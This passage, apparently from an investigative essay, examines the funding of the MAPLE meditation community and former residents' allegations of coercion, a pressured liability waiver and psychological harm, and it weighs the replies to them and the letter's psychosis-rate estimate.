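The grant also came more than three years before Forall put AI at the centre of MAPLE's mission. It can't count as support for a religion to guide AI, or for MAPLE's current work in Vermont. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has listed no other grant to the Center in any round up to 2026, although it expected to distribute more than $63 million in that year's main round. Its list leaves out unsuccessful applicants, so MAPLE may have applied again and been turned down, or may not have applied again.

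### Other donors and MAPLE's accounts

The Frederick Lenz Foundation, which supports Buddhist projects, gave $15,000 in 2017 for training new residents and the same amount in 2019 for OAK. Part of the 2019 grant was for getting to know donors and foundations in the Bay Area, so OAK was seeking local funding at about the time SFF funded it.

Grantable's *Center for Mindful Learning Inc*, a profile compiled from American tax filings, lists several later donors. The Tan Teo Charitable Foundation appears every year from 2020 to 2024. Founders Pledge, a charity with roots in effective altruism through which entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth, appears only in 2022. Its researchers may not have recommended MAPLE, because it also passes on money that its members have decided to give. The profile also lists Morgan Stanley and Vanguard charitable funds, which likewise pass on donations for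 clients, whose names stay private.

Residents raise money too. The Monastic Academy's *Becoming a MAPLE Steward* calls fundraising an important part of leadership training and says that all residents and apprentices may at times have to ask for donations, including from friends and family. A new trainee who knows wealthy or well-connected people could therefore also help MAPLE reach donors.

ProPublica's *Center For Mindful Learning Inc* gives the totals from the Center's tax filings. Its "Contributions" figure combines grants and individual gifts.

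| Year | Total income | Contributions | Contributions as a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $769,944 | $642,626 | 83.5% |
| 2019 | $587,400 | $407,371 | 69.4% |
| 2020 | $1,101,025 | $888,770 | 80.7% |
| 2021 | $991,418 | $757,200 | 76.4% |
| 2022 | $993,342 | $823,452 | 82.9% |
| 2023 | $650,421 | $543,070 | 83.5% |

Over the six years, donations made up about 80% of MAPLE's income, and most of the rest came from its programmes. SFF's $100,000 was about 2.5% of those donations. It would have mattered much more to a new branch in its first year. As far as is publicly known, though, MAPLE as a whole has never depended on money from AI risk funders.

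Donations to MAPLE fell by a third in 2023, the year it turned to AI. Much of the drop may be due to the Founders Pledge grant, which had raised the 2022 total, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the new mission put donors off. The filings show no immediate surge in donations after the change.

They also show that the head teacher's post paid more than the $30,000 a year the former resident guessed. According to ProPublica, the Center paid Forall, as president and chair, $40,000 a year from 2019 to 2021, $43,333 in 2022 and $36,250 in 2023. Those are modest sums for someone running an organisation of that size. The Center took in more than it spent in each of the six years and had net assets of $2.6 million at the end of 2023, so a shortage of money probably did not cause the fall in MAPLE's numbers.

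## Former residents' accounts of harm and the replies to them

Seven or eight residents walked out of MAPLE together in 2023, when it had plenty of money. By then, former trainees had been complaining for years about how it treated people. The complaint that drew the most scrutiny concerned OAK, its California branch.

### The 2021 open letter about OAK

In December 2021 Shekinah Alegra, a former OAK apprentice, published *An Open Letter to the Monastic Academy and community members*. She alleged that OAK's executive director had sexually assaulted her during her month there in late 2020, and that the organisation had covered it up. She said its leaders kept her out of meetings about the incident and pressed her to sign a letter calling the encounter consensual. She also alleged misleading recruitment, poorly trained leaders and unsafe retreats, and said she knew of twenty to twenty-five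 other reports of negligence or abuse. She posted a link on LessWrong because MAPLE recruited there.

The former director published a post disputing Alegra's account, and she replied with a second post explaining why she considered the encounter sexual assault. They also disagreed about the letter she signed. He said the two of them were asked to write down their relationship and intentions together. She said Forall had told him to write it, and that she signed under pressure so that "everyone can relax and feel safe". She thought the organisation was afraid she would sue or speak publicly. In both accounts, someone wanted an apprentice to put a romantic relationship in writing, which suggests the monastery was worried about what she might say later.

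Better evidence about the paperwork came from the July 2026 letter, whose writer described their own part in it. The writer had flown to California in 2020 with a small team to manage the situation, and got Alegra to sign a second document, a five-page liability waiver that someone had found on the internet. With guidance from OAK's leaders and from Forall by phone, the team planned to ask her when she was in a good mood. The writer carried the waiver for two days. On Alegra's last evening, the writer drove her and the director to a viewpoint over the Bay, left them alone for twenty minutes, and produced the waiver just before she had to leave for her train. Alegra made a joke and signed it without reading it. A few weeks later, a thief took the only copy from the writer's car.

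People rarely invent stories that make them look this bad, so this is good evidence that OAK set out to protect itself from her, though not of what happened between Alegra and the director. The author arrived afterwards and believed at the time that the encounter had been consensual, but now believes Alegra after reading her account. The two have since been through private mediation, and she reviewed this part of the letter before publication, so their accounts are not fully independent.

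MAPLE published a question-and-answer page in reply, and people from the community took questions on LessWrong. MAPLE's side said that the former director was now training in Vermont and that it did not blame Alegra for breaking community rules. Alegra replied that nobody had clearly told her the rules and that she had no choice in what happened. She also said that none of MAPLE's statements addressed her main complaint, Forall's part in directing the response. One reader asked MAPLE either to justify the pressure to sign or to admit that it was wrong. A Vermont resident, replying in a personal capacity, said that people there were still investigating.

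Alegra also objected to the investigation. She said the board member due to oversee it had invested heavily in MAPLE's village and was closely related to one of the four men whose conduct the letter criticised. She wanted a reputable outside investigator, but no outside inquiry appears to have followed.

According to the July 2026 letter, the whole MAPLE community questioned the former director, who had already lost his post, and treated the matter as his personal misconduct. People dismissed Alegra's supporters as unsuited to Forall's "aggressive teaching style". This was a poor answer to Alegra, who had never trained under him. *What is MAPLE to me?*, which the letter's author sent to the board in January 2022 and now regrets, had made the same argument.

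### Two reports and a departure

The July letter is also the main source for how MAPLE handled criticism from then on. Weeks after Alegra's letter, Forall asked a resident trained as a therapist to interview former trainees. The eleven who took part praised the retreats, the depth of practice and the closeness of the community. They also described severe distress at Forall's teaching about societal collapse, his volatility, and a high-pressure environment that led to panic attacks and hospital visits. When they complained, leaders tended to treat the complaint as a projection of the complainer's own problems.

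The interviewer proposed exit interviews, better ways to give feedback and an accountability board. The interviewer also sent Forall an unfinished report with questions about how to proceed. Forall never replied, but months later he told the community in passing that the report "lacked clarity".

Eleven interviews cannot show how common the harm was. But it would be hard to dismiss this report as an attack by enemies, because Forall had chosen the interviewer, a resident who reported benefits as well as problems and asked for only moderate reforms. If the letter's account is right, Forall rejected criticism about as mild as he was likely to get.

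A harsher report, about fifty pages long, reached the board in 2023. It contained testimony from more than a dozen former members, including former leaders and two of MAPLE's cofounders. It seems to have led only to a change of board members. Nobody explicitly told the residents that the report existed, but they heard Forall call its author "malevolent".

Seven people left together in September 2023, after the sudden turn to AI. The letter's author, who was one of them, says they had all lost faith in the institution. Forall told the remaining residents that those who left served the god of humanism and lacked integrity. In two MAPLE Tales from 2024, residents tell Forall that many people have left, then accept his correction that it was "only one or two". The letter's author believes both stories refer to the 2023 departures. The passages give no date, so Forall might have meant something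 else, but a reader of MAPLE's website would not learn from them that seven people had left at once.

Leaving before the end of an agreed term seems to have been especially difficult. One resident of several years offered to stay a few weeks to hand over their work, but MAPLE's leaders gave them 24 hours to pack. No one still living there contacted them in the following months.

### The 2025 post and the July 2026 letter

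In *Briefly on MAPLE, and the broader community*, Herschel criticized what MAPLE had achieved but was much less troubled by its severity, and wanted critics to weigh that severity against MAPLE's aims. Herschel considered sleep deprivation, intensive indoctrination, and heavy social demands from an abbot and peers standard in monastic traditions, though not their main techniques.

The July 2026 letter is much more damning. It is organised around the BITE model, a checklist of control over behaviour, information, thought and emotion. Steven Hassan, a therapist who had left the Unification Church, drew it up from his own experience and that of hundreds of former members of similar groups.

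Under behaviour, the letter covers the schedule, the solitary retreats and Forall's involvement in residents' relationships. The author knows of one case in which he made a breakup with an outside partner a condition of joining a retreat, and remembers about seven times when he urged or told couples to have children. Once, when a tired resident nodded off during a talk, Forall ordered everyone to look at his face for the remaining ninety minutes. Each time he caught someone looking away, about twenty times in all, the whole room had to stand up and sit down again.

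Information control includes Forall's rule that any other teachers residents studied must be both Asian and ordained. Seeing a therapist counted against a resident. A microphone now records the private interviews. MAPLE says this is so that residents can get the recordings by email instead of bringing their own recorders. The author worries because leaders can presumably listen too, and people confess things there that they are ashamed of.

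The claims about thought and emotion are harder to separate. Residents, including the author, learned to treat distrust of Forall as a delusion and to meditate until it went away. Forall scored residents on trustworthiness, partly by whether they trusted their teacher. He alternated between affection and ridicule. In May 2021 he shouted at a newcomer who did not know that lying down during a talk was forbidden, and then began talking sweetly about snakes. During a COVID outbreak on a 2022 retreat, he mocked people who needed rest and gave interviews in a small, badly ventilated room while he had the virus himself.

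About half the letter's quotations come from linked recordings or writings, and the rest from memory. Readers can check the October 2020 talk at OAK in which Forall called the ordinary mind untrustworthy. He told five young professionals, most of them new to meditation, that Hitler had done less harm than modern people were doing, and that anyone not horrified at themselves was not listening. He also told them that he loved and believed in them, and the next day he gave three hours of praise. According to the letter, one of the five had a "psychosis-like event" at the retreat, swung between distrusting and supporting Forall, and eventually gave OAK a large sum.

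The most serious charge is that Forall accepts this sort of damage in advance. The author says Forall was willing to leave students "permanently unable to participate in the economy" and once asked a roomful of residents what proportion of traumatised students would be acceptable.

The author remains grateful to Forall and warns readers against treating him as a cartoon villain. Several friends paid the author's living costs during the months of writing, including Oliver Habryka of LessWrong, who had taken part in the 2019 funding round that supported OAK. The author says these supporters did not guide the letter's conclusions, which predated the money. The funding is a reason to check the letter's claims, but much of the letter describes events that other people witnessed and could contradict.

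### MAPLE's replies and the break with Young

MAPLE published an official response on LessWrong and the Inside Maple Substack. In a separate personal defence, Goldenberg called the harsh criticisms "spurious or confused" and asked readers not to skip to the answers, because they depend on the earlier case for a new monastery. That request is reasonable for judging whether a punishing schedule is worthwhile. But the case for a new monastery does not help defend the waiver, which would have been a shabby way to treat Alegra even if MAPLE were right about everything else. Goldenberg deserves some credit for speaking up shortly before leaving, when silence would have been safer for finding a job.

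Residents also corrected details in the letter. Its author changed a phrase about the cyborgregore and conceded that a sentence about ordination could be read as meaning lay ordination.

Other replies were about the critics. In a video that MAPLE uploaded, a longtime member attributed the reports to self-sabotage and to "young people who have problems". MAPLE also sent a newsletter that portrayed a visiting New Yorker reporter as an evangelist for the "mainstream cult", months before the magazine published Sam Kriss's *The Buddhist A.I. Sect That Wants to Take Over Silicon Valley* (2026).

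The most useful exchange was about Shinzen Young, because two people who were in the same room gave different accounts of what happened. According to the letter, Young said in early 2022 that he would continue his support only if Forall talked less often to trainees about societal collapse and nuclear or climate apocalypse, and stopped giving them intellectually heavy professional jobs as part of their unpaid training. The author remembers Forall summoning everyone after a call with Young and pacing while he attacked Young's integrity and "Materialist Humanist" worldview.

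Another participant remembered the meeting differently. In this account, Forall said it was great that someone had finally made concrete recommendations, read out all three, and asked residents to consider them carefully. The participant also said that MAPLE adopted some changes and invited Young to lead the next lay ordination, but that Young declined.

The author replied that Forall had asked the question rhetorically, in a tone that made the right answer obvious. The executive director and the head of care were alarmed enough to meet him the next morning and urge him to get professional help, but he refused. The author also insisted that Young had set red lines, and asked what the third one was and which changes MAPLE had made.

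These memories conflict less than they seem to. Forall could have read out the conditions, invited comments and ridiculed Young in the same meeting. Young's refusal of the invitation would also make sense if he had set conditions and MAPLE had met only some of them. The other participant mentioned wanting to check a recording of the meeting, which, if it exists, could resolve most of the differences.

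### Is this ordinary monastic discipline?

The letter's author, who has visited four other monasteries, concedes that short sleep, unpaid work and a dress code are common in stricter ones. The author felt destabilised after the solitary retreats at MAPLE, but not after a 90-day retreat under a different teacher.

One participant in the discussion said that almost any traditionally trained teacher would cheerfully admit that the masters they revere scream at students and demean them. If so, the complaint about Forall's shouting is partly a complaint about the tradition. Another reader had defended MAPLE on similar grounds, assuming its critics were unused to intense training, but changed their mind after hearing from someone who clearly knew such training and was still worried.

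The comparison with other monasteries accounts for the hours and probably much of the harshness that former residents describe. It does not account for having apprentices phone their relatives for donations, recording private interviews, or giving a resident of several years a day to leave. The author knows of no other monastery that combines such things. Another reader pointed out that the comparison assumes monasteries are good for people, though even a very old practice can injure someone.

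### Does the checklist assume its conclusion?

Herschel objected to the letter's framework more than to its facts, arguing that a model designed to condemn high control leads people to condemn it even where it is appropriate. Herschel also argued that, from MAPLE's point of view, its behaviour is largely a reasonable response to a society facing self-inflicted extinction.

A critic replied that the same could be said of Heaven's Gate, whose members killed themselves in 1997 believing they would board a spaceship. Someone else thought Heaven's Gate could easily have been answered on its own terms, by asking whether there was a spaceship. This person had had a terrible experience at MAPLE, but wanted the letter either to deny that doom was imminent or to accept that it was and show that MAPLE was handling it badly.

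Herschel is right about the checklist. Armies control their recruits' sleep, clothes, information and emotions, and many soldiers are glad they joined. One reader who had given the author feedback said that people often look for high control because they want someone to turn them into a different sort of person. What matters for them is whether this teacher will turn them into someone they want to be, and the reader did not think MAPLE looked good by that measure. Hassan's list also comes from people who had left groups they regretted joining, so it was unlikely to show how many strict groups do no harm.

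But the letter's objections do not depend on the BITE model. Someone who had never heard of it could still object to a teacher ridiculing sick people, or to leaders asking for feedback and then ignoring it. The model mostly adds the word "cult", which MAPLE sometimes cheerfully uses for itself.

### Training, selection and the psychosis estimate

MAPLE's defenders often say that people who came to harm were a poor fit for the training. Two former residents' accounts lend this some support. Herschel thinks most residents arrive traumatised. The other, who usually advises people not to go, says most are drawn there because they have nowhere else to go or are looking for an authority they lack in themselves. One commenter added that learning about AI risk can by itself disrupt people's rest, hobbies and trust in ordinary morality.

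The author answers that many people, including the author, left with severe problems they had not had before, and that several others report trauma from close relationships with Forall despite having done little or no training. Some former residents heard Forall's judging voice in their heads for months or had recurring nightmares about MAPLE. Whatever made them vulnerable, the content of those voices and nightmares came from MAPLE. Most likely MAPLE attracts fragile people and then puts them under strain, which is a reason to screen carefully. The author says OAK did not screen newcomers for mental health problems in 2020.

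The only rate of harm the letter estimates is for psychosis. The author knows five residents who, in the author's judgement, had some sort of psychosis during or after training, over about five years. Two of them were hospitalised involuntarily. These are not diagnoses, and the author is not certain about each case and admits that others would disagree. Dividing five by the roughly thirty-five people living at MAPLE gives 14%, which the letter compares with a lifetime rate of about 3% among American adults. The author separately knows five residents who had suicidal thoughts, one of whom survived an attempt.

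Dividing the five cases by thirty-five is wrong because thirty-five is the number of people living there at one time, while the cases come from everyone who passed through in five years. According to the letter, "many hundreds" of people passed through over more than fifteen years. If that means 500 people arriving at a steady rate over fifteen years, about 167 trained there in any five-year period.

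| People who trained in the period | Five suspected cases | Two involuntary hospital admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 35 (the letter's figure) | 14.3% | 5.7% |
| 100 | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| 167 | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| 300 | 1.7% | 0.7% |

Five cases among 167 trainees is a rate of 3%, the same as the lifetime risk that was cited to make the rate look alarming. But this comparison favors MAPLE too much, because the cases fall within about five years. Spread evenly over sixty years, a 3% lifetime risk comes to 0.25% in five years, or less than half a case among 167 people. Psychosis often begins in early adulthood and most residents are in their twenties and thirties, so one case might be a fairer expectation. Five cases would still be well above that, while two could easily be chance.

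So the 14% figure should be dropped, but the worry behind it is still reasonable if the author has judged most of the five cases correctly. The count could be too high, since some of the five people may have had something other than psychosis. It could also be too low, since the author is sure that nobody mentioned some episodes, and apprentices who stayed a month and fell ill at home would be the easiest to miss.
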